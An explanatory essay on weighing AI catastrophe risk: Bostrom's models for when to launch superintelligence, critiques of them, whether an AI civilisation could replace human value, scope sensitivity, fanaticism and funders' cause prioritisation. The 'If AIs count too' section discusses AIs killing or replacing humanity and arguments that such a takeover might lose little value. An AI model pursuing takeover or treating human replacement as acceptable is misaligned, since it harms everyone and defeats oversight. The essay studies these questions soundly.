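Discounting future years makes people more cautious here because most of the benefit lies centuries away. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, while the 40 years people already have are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is twice as good, it rises to 72%. If the improvement in quality is large enough, discounting can favor an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

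Bostrom also allows for people who value extra years less the more they already have. This makes them somewhat more cautious. If we keep the discount and the better life, and assume a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this change raises the best delay from 6.7 years to 8.4.

Another model separates the time before anyone can build the system from a pause between building it and releasing it. Researchers can learn more once they have the real system to study, so Bostrom assumes that the risk then falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, at 25% for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The risk nearly halves in the first 1.3 years. If the system is available now and the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up the advice to build quickly and then pause before release as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on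 safety progress speeding up once the system exists, though, and nobody has measured the assumed rates. If the most useful safety research has to happen before developers choose a design, hurrying to build the system would be a mistake.

### The old and the young

Even people who are alive now have different interests. An 80-year-old with perhaps eight years left can't wait long for safer AI. If the risk from launching falls by 10% a year, the formula implies that this person should want to launch at any risk below about 54%. For a 20-year-old with 60 years left, the threshold is about 13%. If the risk starts at 50%, the older person should want to launch immediately and the younger one should want to wait almost 13 years. The real gap is probably larger, because the model uses the same chance of death every year for the young person, whose actual chance stays low for decades.

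Bostrom argues that prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse off, should want an earlier launch than utilitarians. People who are old, sick or very poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them will die during a delay.

A prioritarian could reply that the young are worse off in one respect, since they haven't yet had a full life. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond it adds little. This view would favor much longer delays. Bostrom rejects it because illness and loneliness may be the only reasons people value old age less. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but not that anyone would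 value life after 800 years as much as they did in their eighties.

Many people also care about relatives of other ages. Grandparents may accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, while grandchildren may want to save their grandparents. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

### The same forecasts with different populations

Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5% gives the right average life expectancy, but it is much too high for the next few years. Bostrom also reports that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 1% of the people now alive. Short delays therefore cause far fewer deaths than the model implies. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so 0.9% is a reasonable figure for the next decade. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using 0.9% in the formula changes the best delay from eight months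 to nearly ten years.

An analyst with an impersonal view can use the same forecasts of risk and progress. The table below compares the results if the risk falls by 10% a year. The last two rows assume that a surviving civilisation would last a billion years, and one of them also includes a 0.1% annual chance that something other than AI ends humanity before the launch. All four rows leave out discounting and improvements in quality of life.

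| Who counts | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, 2.5% dying each year | Launch at once | 8 months |
| People now alive, 0.9% dying each year | Launch at once | Nearly 10 years |
| All future people, with other extinction risks | 16 years | 29 years |
| All future people, with no other extinction risks | 147 years | 160 years |

When the risk starts at 5%, launching at once is best for people alive today but a serious mistake for someone who counts everyone who might ever live. The row with other extinction risks shows that an impersonal view doesn't always require waiting a century or more. If superintelligence would protect us from engineered pandemics or nuclear war, each year without it is dangerous too. Even then, someone with an impersonal view would keep waiting until the risk from AI was below 1%.

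Most people's views probably lie somewhere in between. A reader of Bostrom's paper reran the original model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to about 1,008. At that rate of decline, the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

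A modest fall in average life expectancy can mean that some people lose almost everything they stood to gain. About a quarter of the people now alive would die during those 11 years at the model's death rate, and about a tenth would die at the more realistic rate.

### What Bostrom leaves out

Bostrom had planned to include the impersonal view in the 2026 paper but set it aside for later work that, he says, might never get done. He also leaves out considerations he calls "arcane", such as infinite ethics, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and digital minds with moral status. He thinks these matter but wants to start with considerations that most educated people would recognize.

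Bostrom also doesn't analyze in detail how to carry out a delay. He warns that a moratorium could push development into secret or military programs, or become permanent. For these and other reasons, he says the paper's models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

Some readers complained that Bostrom's paper also neglects other ways of living longer. It does model a large fall in death rates before the launch, which lengthens the best pause. When a reader suggested cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-aging medicine would be a good reason to delay AI for longer. But the main results don't include an estimate of how likely such progress is, and that likelihood matters a great deal to a 30-year-old who can wait 20 years for it.

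### Objections to Bostrom's paper

Besides objecting to the numbers, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's statement about taking a person-affecting perspective works as a "deniability clause". Readers will see a case for rushing, and Bostrom can always answer that it was only a calculation from one point of view. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which calculations they publish now and which they postpone, and he worries that policymakers will take Bostrom's literally.

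Häggström also complains that most of the analysis measures people's well-being and ignores what they want. Someone alive today may care a lot about future generations, but the models give this preference no weight. Häggström suspects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, though he has no survey to support this. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom never discusses consent.

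Bostrom answered similar complaints from readers online. He said he doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct or the one he would endorse overall. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. His earlier papers did this for the impersonal view, which he thinks is even further from how governments decide. He also said that analysts can help a patient weigh an operation and still leave the decision to the patient.

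This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker defence of presenting it with the surgery comparison. Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only on a person-affecting view. Surgery puts one consenting patient at risk, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who refused. A failed launch would also prevent the existence of everyone who might have lived later.

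Bostrom is right that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who will live centuries from now. But as one of his critics replied, caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. Governments plan how to store nuclear waste for hundreds of years, and few politicians would be unconcerned if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived out a happy life.

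Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the probability of doom can also mean the expected share of the population that dies. A reader pointed out that the simple model would then favor a policy that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years, because the average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40. The model gives this policy the same score as a 97% chance of killing everyone, although almost anyone would call the policy monstrous.

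The reader then argued that the gamble is worse, because a surviving 3% can have children and rebuild, but if everyone dies there are no future generations. So anyone who cares even slightly about the future, and who thinks it is horrible to sacrifice the 97%, should reject the gamble too.

Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that a launch would raise life expectancy if the risk were below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match. The killing would also make outcomes less equal, because some people would live for centuries while others died at once.

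Equality is a real difference, since nobody in the gamble lives longer because someone else was sacrificed. But that doesn't answer the point about future generations, and neither do Bostrom's more complicated models, which still add up each existing person's prospects separately. They count a 20% chance that everyone dies together the same as a 20% chance of death for each person independently, even though more than six billion people would almost certainly survive in the second case. Anyone who thinks this difference matters needs to give humanity's survival some weight of its own, or count the people who would live later.

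### If AIs count too

The calculation so far has included only humans, but utilitarians have traditionally counted any being that can feel or have preferences. Some opponents of delay have used this to challenge the impersonal case for waiting.

That case assumes that an existential catastrophe would destroy almost all future value, as an asteroid strike that left no civilisation behind clearly would. But if AIs killed or replaced us, they might build a civilisation of their own, with enormous numbers of minds living good lives. From an impartial utilitarian view, the loss would then be much smaller than the argument assumes. According to these opponents, people who still think the loss outweighs everything else must be relying on a preference for the human species.

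The opponents agree that it would be terrible for AI to kill everyone alive today. But people alive today also have a lot to gain from AI, so the opponents say concern for them may favor developing it quickly. They give the example of a ten-year pause that cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people would die each year of the pause, or 680 million in total, 8.3% of the people now alive. On these figures, a pause saves more existing people than die during it only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasts.

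This assumes that AI would otherwise save all of those people from the first day, which is too optimistic because new treatments need trials and take years to reach most patients. Someone who expects safety research to reduce the risk by several percentage points a year should also want the pause, even if future people don't count. The economist Charles Jones has modeled a similar trade-off between growth and the risk of extinction.

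The challenge to the impersonal case depends on v, the expected value of an AI civilisation as a share of the value of a civilisation that humans kept control of. In the example with a billion-year future, cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point is worth about 10 million × (1 − v) years of delay. That is a million years if v is 90%, and 100,000 years if v is 99%. Opponents therefore need to show that v is almost exactly 100%, or higher, and not only that AIs might have good lives.

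One reason v may be lower is that AIs may not be conscious. We know that humans are, while an AI civilisation could be full of activity that nobody experiences. Opponents reply that many theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a computer could also do. Octopuses are probably conscious, although their last common ancestor with us was a very simple worm, so consciousness may not be especially rare. These are good reasons not to assume that AIs will lack it. But any real chance that they will lack it lowers v, unless a conscious AI civilisation would be better than ours by enough to make up for that chance.

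AIs might also pursue worthless goals, such as filling the universe with paperclips. The opponents answer that a goal can look pointless from outside and still satisfy whoever has it, as a person might get real pleasure from an expensive watch. This reply works only if reaching a goal feels good to the AI or if satisfying preferences has value in itself, and a system might be extremely good at making paperclips without enjoying it. The opponents also expect AIs that learn from human writing to pick up many human ideas about what matters, but an AI could learn what humans mean by friendship without wanting friends.

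Other critics say that AIs may not inherit what we value. Our grandchildren will disagree with us about many things, but they will share our genes and much of our culture, so they will probably still care about love, fairness and curiosity. The opponents reply that every generation dies and loses control of the future to people with different values, and that nobody would accept an argument for keeping people with "North American values" in control of it. But a preference for certain values doesn't have to be a preference for a species, since a consequentialist who cares about friendship and knowledge could welcome AIs that had both and would be sorry if humans lost them.

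Some defenders of delay simply prefer that humanity continues, and a few say so openly. Their opponents are right that classic utilitarianism doesn't include this preference. They suggest that most people don't hold it very strongly either, and offer a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive has 100 happy years and dies painlessly, and then conscious aliens settle the world. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and dies in pain, but new humans replace them. Most people would probably choose the first. But that future is also far more pleasant for everyone now alive, so the choice doesn't isolate how much people value the survival of the species. A fairer test would give people the same lives in both futures and change only who came afterwards.

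If v is very uncertain, that is a reason to wait. Humans who stayed in control could study whether AIs are conscious and decide later whether to share the future with them or hand it over. If AIs took over first and turned out to feel nothing, nobody could reverse the takeover. Opponents object that people will die while humanity decides, and that humans may never use the choice well. On an impersonal view, the deaths matter little compared with a billion years of future, so the second objection is more serious. On a person-affecting view, the deaths are a large part of the harm of waiting.

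Concern for AI welfare can also be a reason to delay, even when there is no danger of a takeover. Companies might run billions of AIs that feel something like fear or stress while they work, because such states helped them do the job. If we can't yet tell whether AIs have such feelings, a few years of research before building them on that scale could prevent a great deal of suffering. An analyst who gives AI welfare any weight should include this possibility, along with the chance that the AIs would enjoy their lives.

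## Deciding how much the size of a harm counts

Two analysts who count the same people can still disagree about how much worse a million deaths are than a thousand. Scope sensitivity means valuing the prevention of a harm according to the harm's size. Few people object to this in principle, but people often place the same value on preventing two harms when one is a hundred times larger than the other. Those who consistently multiply a harm's size by its probability get strange results when the harm is enormous and the probability is tiny.

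### Number, probability and duration

The number of people harmed, the probability of the harm and its duration all affect how large a harm is, and a person can be sensitive to one of these and not to the others. AI-written scam messages might cheat 2,000 people or 200,000. A medical system might have a 1% or a 10% chance of missing a tumour. Someone whom a face-recognition system wrongly identifies as a thief might spend a night or a year in jail.

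Giving weight to the size of a harm doesn't require utilitarianism. Suppose a coastguard officer can reach a boat with fifty people on it or a boat with five, but not both. She will normally go to the fifty. She might still refuse to throw a passenger overboard to make room for two more, because she accepts a side constraint against killing. If her son were on the smaller boat, she might go there first. In both cases she can still think that fifty deaths are much worse than five.

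She can also think that fifty deaths are less than ten times as bad as five, which a utilitarian must reject, at least if each death causes the same loss of welfare.

### What people would pay to save birds

The best-known evidence that people neglect scope comes from a study prompted by an oil spill. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected government economists to price the damage by contingent valuation, which means asking people what they would pay for something that has no market price, so it hired researchers to test the method. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil, where migrating waterfowl land and die. The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in how many deaths the covers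 would prevent each year.

| Bird deaths prevented each year | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

Answers varied a lot within each group, so the study could have missed a modest rise. Given the reported spread, the true mean for 200,000 birds might be about $37 higher than the mean for 2,000. But that would be an increase of less than 50% for a hundred times as many birds.

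In a companion experiment, researchers asked people what they would pay to reduce the damage from small oil spills or from all spills. People who named their own figure offered more on average for small spills alone than for all spills. When the researchers instead asked whether people would pay a stated amount, 34% agreed to $1,000, although only 3% of those who named their own figure had offered that much.

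Desvousges and colleagues concluded that the method was not accurate enough to decide what a company should pay. The result was convenient for Exxon, but it seems to have surprised the researchers. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the bird survey to pass such a simple test.

Economists still argue about what these answers measure. People may have named a sum they would be happy to give to a good cause, with little regard for the number of birds. Some may have cared about the species rather than individual birds, and a large population can soon replace its losses. Kevin Boyle, one of the study's authors, noted in a foreword to the 2010 edition that each person saw only one number. Shoppers can compare a small box with a large one, but someone who sees only the figure of 20,000 birds may have no idea whether that is a lot. Boyle cites evidence that people respond more to scope when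 they can compare several options, although those surveys may also overstate what people would really pay by a larger amount.

In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, the economist Richard Carson accepts that a survey can produce results like these but denies that they are typical. Critics had claimed that few other studies put the question to separate groups, but Carson counted more than 30 that did. The argument hasn't ended. The OECD says governments use the method widely, but the economist Jerry Hausman called it "hopeless" in 2012.

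The bird study is good evidence that people can ignore the size of a harm when they see only one number, but weak evidence that they don't care about size. A government that wants to know what citizens would pay to prevent AI disasters should at least show them disasters of several sizes side by side.

People also have trouble with small probabilities. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) cites a study in which many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million.

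### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills almost everyone and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction ends humanity's future. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was bigger.

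Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with about 2,100 members of the British and American public, asking about catastrophes that kill 80% or 100% of people. They counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if those participants thought going from 80% to 100% was a bigger loss than going from no catastrophe to 80%. Other groups saw different versions of the question. Shulman and Thornley took their survey figures from the British sample.

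| What the question described | UK: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| A catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

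These percentages leave out people who didn't rank extinction as the worst outcome and no catastrophe as the best. All the increases from the first row are statistically significant except the American one for sterility.

Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the victims and forget the long term. The zebra and sterility questions make the immediate suffering less vivid, and more people then notice what is special about extinction. The researchers also asked the basic question of people whose main cause was reducing existential risk. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder.

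But the usual answer, that the first loss is bigger, follows from counting every death equally if only people now alive count. With 8 billion people alive, the first 80% is 6.4 billion deaths and the last 20% is 1.6 billion. The experiment mostly shows whether people think about future generations and what they expect those generations' lives to be like. The question about a wonderful future also specifies that humanity will recover, which the basic question leaves open.

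People may also care how long humanity lasts, separately from how many people ever live. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a small, long-lasting humanity, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner.

Later work makes it less likely that bad arithmetic alone explains low spending on extinction risk. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median American put the chance of extinction within about a century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% to be society's top priority. A 30% chance amounts to an expected 2.4 billion deaths. The Chinese medians were 15% for the estimated chance and 40% for the threshold. These figures cover extinction from any cause, and some of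 the questions gave AI as one example among others.

The researchers then tried to change people's minds. Before asking about extinction, they asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. These participants then set a lower threshold for extinction, with a median of 9.5% instead of 20%, but gave it no more priority over healthcare, education and other issues than the control group did. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences, and 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. The training didn't change their priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

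Perhaps the participants doubted that more money would help much. How the question is asked also matters. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. When another group ranked extinction risk against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind law and order. An analyst can't determine from surveys like these how much size should count, and will have to choose a rule and defend it.

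### A thousand certain deaths or a small chance of eight billion

Suppose a government can either prevent an accident that will certainly kill 1,000 people or remove a 0.01% chance that AI kills all 8 billion. If every death counts equally, the AI risk amounts to 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 expected deaths, so it is 800 times worse than the accident. If badness instead grows with the square root of the number of deaths, the accident scores √1,000 ≈ 31.6 and the AI risk scores 0.0001 × √8,000,000,000 ≈ 8.9, so the accident is about three and a half times worse.

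| How badness grows | Accident | AI risk | Chance of AI killing everyone at which the two are equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to deaths | 1,000 | 800,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| With the square root of deaths | 31.6 | 8.9 | 1 in 2,800 |

The two analysts could agree on every forecast and still spend the money differently. The square root is only one possible rule. More generally, badness could be deaths raised to some power, which is 1 for proportional counting and 0.5 for the square root. The AI risk is worse whenever that power is above about 0.58.

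The main argument for proportional counting is that the millionth person to die loses as much as the first. If we count the square root of the number of deaths instead, the first death adds 1 to the total, but one more death after a million others adds only 0.0005, a difference that would be hard to explain to the last victim's family.

Taking the square root of deaths also makes the score depend on how an analyst groups events. If 100 accidents each kill 100 people, each accident scores 10, for a total of 1,000. If the analyst treats them as a single disaster with 10,000 deaths, the score is 100. A company responsible for these accidents could make its product look a tenth as harmful by reporting them as one event.

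The square-root rule also favors gambling with lives. In a choice between 1,000 certain deaths and a coin toss that kills either 3,000 people or nobody, the coin toss kills 1,500 people on average. But its badness score is 0.5 × √3,000 = 27.4, which is lower than the √1,000 = 31.6 for the certain deaths, so the rule ranks it as better. People who choose slower-growing badness out of caution may not want this.

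On the other hand, the square-root rule is closer to how most people react to large numbers, and it keeps one speculative scenario from taking the whole budget. But an analyst who doubts the scenario can lower its probability, which expresses the doubt more honestly than giving less weight to the deaths. Some people would save the 1,000 because each of them faces certain death, while the AI risk gives each person only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. They object to adding up small risks across many people, and they can do so without thinking that each additional death matters less.

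The badness of a disaster may also grow faster than the number of deaths. A country that loses 1% of its people still has hospitals and farms, but one that loses 90% may not be able to feed the survivors. And if everyone dies, there are no future generations. It seems best to start by counting deaths among people now alive proportionally, then add these further losses separately so readers can see how much they contribute.

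### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Proportional counting has its most serious problem when the possible stakes have no limit. In a 2009 paper, Bostrom describes a mugger who has forgotten his weapon, so he asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him something far more valuable the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but can't be completely certain that he is lying. If Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise, the mugger only has to promise something worth more than a quadrillion times as much as the wallet. Someone who maximizes expected value would then hand it over.

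Wilkinson's version involves a charitable donation. You can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. Your donation to the research has a minute chance of letting infinitely many happy minds exist in the distant future, so its expected value is higher, even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

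Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the view that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, however small, some finite benefit is large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure benefit. Most people think it is absurd to prefer such a tiny chance.

Taking the square root of a harm's size doesn't avoid the problem, because the square root also grows without limit. Bostrom's figure for the lives lost if settling space is delayed by a century is 10²³. With square roots, a one-in-ten-billion chance of losing that many lives still scores as high as 1,000 certain deaths. Giving up total utilitarianism may not help either. Wilkinson notes that expected value leads to similar results when combined with prioritarianism or many other theories of what makes outcomes good.

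Rejecting fanaticism outright is also hard. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time, which seems a good trade. He then offers a ticket for a hundred years that is 99.9% as likely to work as the last one, and so on. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

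Each trade looked good, but together they were terrible. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory must accept at least one of the following:

- Recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism: you should take all the trades, or others like them.
- Timidity: at some point you may refuse a slightly riskier trade, however much larger the reward is.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

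Non-transitivity makes choosing awkward, because a ministry might find that every option on its list is worse than some other option. The more serious debate is between recklessness and timidity.

Wilkinson argues that people dislike recklessness partly because they are bad at judging small probabilities, like the people who ignored a 1% surgical risk. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that we live only once and so can't expect long shots to succeed. Wilkinson replies that in ethics many people make many such choices, so enough of the long shots may succeed to justify taking them. This reply works for separate gambles, but much less well for human extinction, where everyone may be betting on the same event.

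Recklessness leads to further problems. Suppose a gamble offers a half chance of 2 units of value, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Any prize you win is finite, so if you maximize expected value, you should always want to swap it for another turn, even knowing you'll want to swap the next one too. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories have a similar problem even without expected value. On modest assumptions, a reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward for certain.

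### Putting a limit on value

One way to be timid is to set a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Suppose the badness of n deaths is n / (n + 1 million). This never reaches 1, so no mugger can threaten something bad enough to outweigh every other concern. But 100 million deaths score 0.9901, and the deaths of all 8 billion people score only 0.9999. An official who followed this rule would accept a 99% chance of human extinction to avoid 100 million certain deaths, since 0.99 × 0.9999 is slightly less than 0.9901.

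A higher limit makes this much less extreme. If we replace the 1 million in the formula with 1 trillion, the 0.01% AI risk is still about 794 times worse than the accident, almost the same as with proportional counting. Yet no chance below about one in a billion can outweigh 1,000 certain deaths, however large the possible harm. So someone can reject fanaticism and still treat a small chance of 8 billion deaths as extremely serious.

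The higher limit still has odd results. If a trillion people had already died in a distant galaxy, each new death here would count only a quarter as much. Wilkinson similarly argues that rejecting fanaticism can make what we should do today depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, even though nothing we do can affect them.

Beckstead and Thomas add that long shots can still be the better choice even if value has a limit. They imagine a utopia whose historians say that the past was wonderful too, but can't quite rule out that someone faked the records. If value is close to its limit, helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It could then be better to help only a few people, and only in the unlikely case that the past was terrible, because value would then be further below its limit. They are especially doubtful about limits on badness, since another year of suffering doesn't seem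 to matter less when there has already been so much.

### Ignoring small probabilities

A simpler way to be timid is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, such as 1 in 100,000. But an analyst can divide outcomes as finely as she likes. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe is above the threshold. If she instead lists a hundred ways it could happen, each with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, they all fall below the threshold and she ignores the whole risk.

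Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, in which the analyst sets aside the most extreme outcomes at each end, up to some total probability, and uses them only to break ties. How finely she divides the outcomes no longer matters. But her valuation now changes abruptly at the threshold, so a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one.

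Thresholds also fail badly when many people use them. If a million experiments each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%, even though every laboratory could correctly say that its own risk was below the threshold. A regulator would need to apply the threshold to the combined risk, which means calculating the small risks first.

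In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies to Beckstead and Thomas that we can put formal decision theory aside without being irrational if it leads to paradox. This is sensible advice for a person in a thought experiment, but a public agency would have to say in advance when it will stop using the theory. Otherwise, officials could drop it whenever they disliked the answer.

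### Is the risk from AI that small?

Current estimates of AI risk are disputed, but the ones that motivate most work on AI safety are far higher than one in a quadrillion. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 experts whose median estimate for human extinction this century, from all causes, was 6%. If AI accounted for only a tenth of that, the risk would be 0.6%. This is sixty times the risk in the example above, and even using the square root of the number of deaths, it would score 537, compared with 31.6 for 1,000 certain deaths. People buy insurance and wear seat belts to guard against less likely harms. Someone who thinks the true figure is one in a trillion has a good reason to ignore the risk, but their disagreement is about the forecast, not about fanaticism.

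The chance that one grant or one rule prevents a catastrophe may be far smaller than the chance of the catastrophe. Suppose a thousand projects would together cut the risk from 0.6% to 0.5%. On average, each has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, but the whole programme removes a tenth of a percentage point of risk, or 8 million expected deaths. If the programme is worth funding, it would be odd for a donor to reject every project in it because each one's chance is so small. The donor should still ask for evidence that the projects do reduce the risk.

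Fanaticism becomes a problem when an argument depends on vast numbers of future people. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, a one-in-10²⁰ chance of saving everyone is worth less than a billionth of a life. With 10²³ future lives at stake, the same chance is worth 1,000 lives. An analyst can test whether an argument depends on future people by repeating the calculation without them. If the project is then no longer worth its cost, the case for it depends on a view about future generations, and the analyst should check how small a probability it relies on. If that probability is one in 10²⁰ rather than one in a thousand, the case also requires something close to fanaticism.

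## Ranking problems and projects under a limited budget

Donors who have decided whose deaths count, and how much worse a large disaster is than a small one, still can't pay for everything that would help. They need to know where the next dollar would do the most good. For malaria, they can look at how many lives past programmes saved per dollar. AI safety research has no such record because nobody knows how many catastrophes it has prevented. Many funders therefore start by comparing problems instead.

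### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The usual method asks how much good it would do to solve a problem (scale), how easy it is to make progress (tractability) and how little other people already spend on it (neglectedness). Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, created this method. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, later made it quantitative. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, each factor is a ratio:

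- Scale = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

When an analyst multiplies the three ratios, the percentage of the problem solved cancels because it is the denominator of the first and the numerator of the second. The percentage increase in resources cancels in the same way, leaving good done per extra dollar.

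80,000 Hours estimates tractability by asking what share of a problem people would solve if they doubled the resources going into it. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests 10% to 100% for an easy problem and perhaps 1% for one where progress is slow. Neglectedness is easier to estimate. An extra $1 million doubles the budget of a field that has $1 million, but adds only 0.1% to that of a field with $1 billion.

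Neglectedness matters because people tend to fund the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are most likely logarithmic, meaning each doubling of spending solves about the same amount of the problem. *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the method, objects that 80,000 Hours gives this factor too much weight without much justification. The formula does account for problems that are neglected because nothing useful can be done about them, since their tractability is very low. But a funder who can estimate directly how much of a problem $1 million would solve does not need a separate neglectedness figure.

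### A hypothetical choice between two AI safety projects

Suppose a foundation has $1 million. It can fund either research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control or better screening of synthetic DNA orders, to stop people from designing a pathogen with AI and then buying the parts. The figures below are invented, and each dollar counts as equally useful until the field's budget has doubled.

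| | Control research | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths if nobody solves the problem | 10 million | 1 million |
| Current yearly spending | $500 million | $10 million |
| Share of the problem solved by doubling spending | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths prevented per 1% of the problem solved | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Share solved per 1% increase in spending | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Increase in spending from an extra $1 million | 0.2% | 10% |
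| Deaths prevented by an extra $1 million | 400 | 10,000 |

Loss of control is ten times as big a problem here, but the foundation would prevent 25 times as many deaths by paying for screening. This is because screening is five times as tractable, and the same money would increase its budget by a percentage fifty times as large.

This doesn't mean that the world should spend more on screening than on control research. If returns are logarithmic, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, so an extra dollar for screening would no longer do more good than one for control research once screening's budget had grown 25-fold, to $250 million. After that, a funder should divide new money so that the last dollar does equal good in each.

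The ranking could also reverse for someone who counts future generations, if losing control of AI would end humanity and a pathogen would leave survivors.

Even the 25-fold lead in the example would be too small to give 80,000 Hours reasonable confidence in a ranking. The organization scores each factor on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, then adds the scores. It has reasonable confidence only when the totals differ by at least four points, or a factor of 100, and a 25-fold lead is worth 2.8 points. Its scores sometimes imply that one problem is 10,000 times more pressing than another, but it doesn't believe those differences.

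### How Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours choose now

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes the same three factors, with "importance" in place of scale. Staff begin with a quick investigation, reading background material and interviewing experts. If a cause looks promising, they review the literature in depth, outline a strategy and sometimes make a few trial grants. The organisation sets up a fund and hires someone to lead it only after these steps.

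Lead poisoning is its main example. Lead kills more than 1.5 million people a year, but philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on the problem. There were also known ways to reduce lead poisoning. After the authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, for example, lead levels in people's blood fell by roughly 30%. Coefficient launched a fund in 2024 that spent $42 million in its first year.

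Over the past decade, Coefficient has put much more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability. This makes sense if estimates of tractability are poor, even though a tenfold difference in any of the formula's three factors changes the answer by the same amount. Coefficient found that problems that look hopeless in the second year can become solvable by the fifth. A funder that knows its tractability estimates are often wrong should treat a tenfold difference between two of them as a smaller one.

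Coefficient Giving has also become less focused on the marginal dollar. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says it has historically tried to move money between funds until an extra dollar does about as much good in each. But according to the letter, many of the best grants went to organisations that didn't exist until Coefficient recruited a founder, so a ranking of existing projects would have missed them. For this reason, Coefficient now wants staff to spend more of their attention on ambitious goals.

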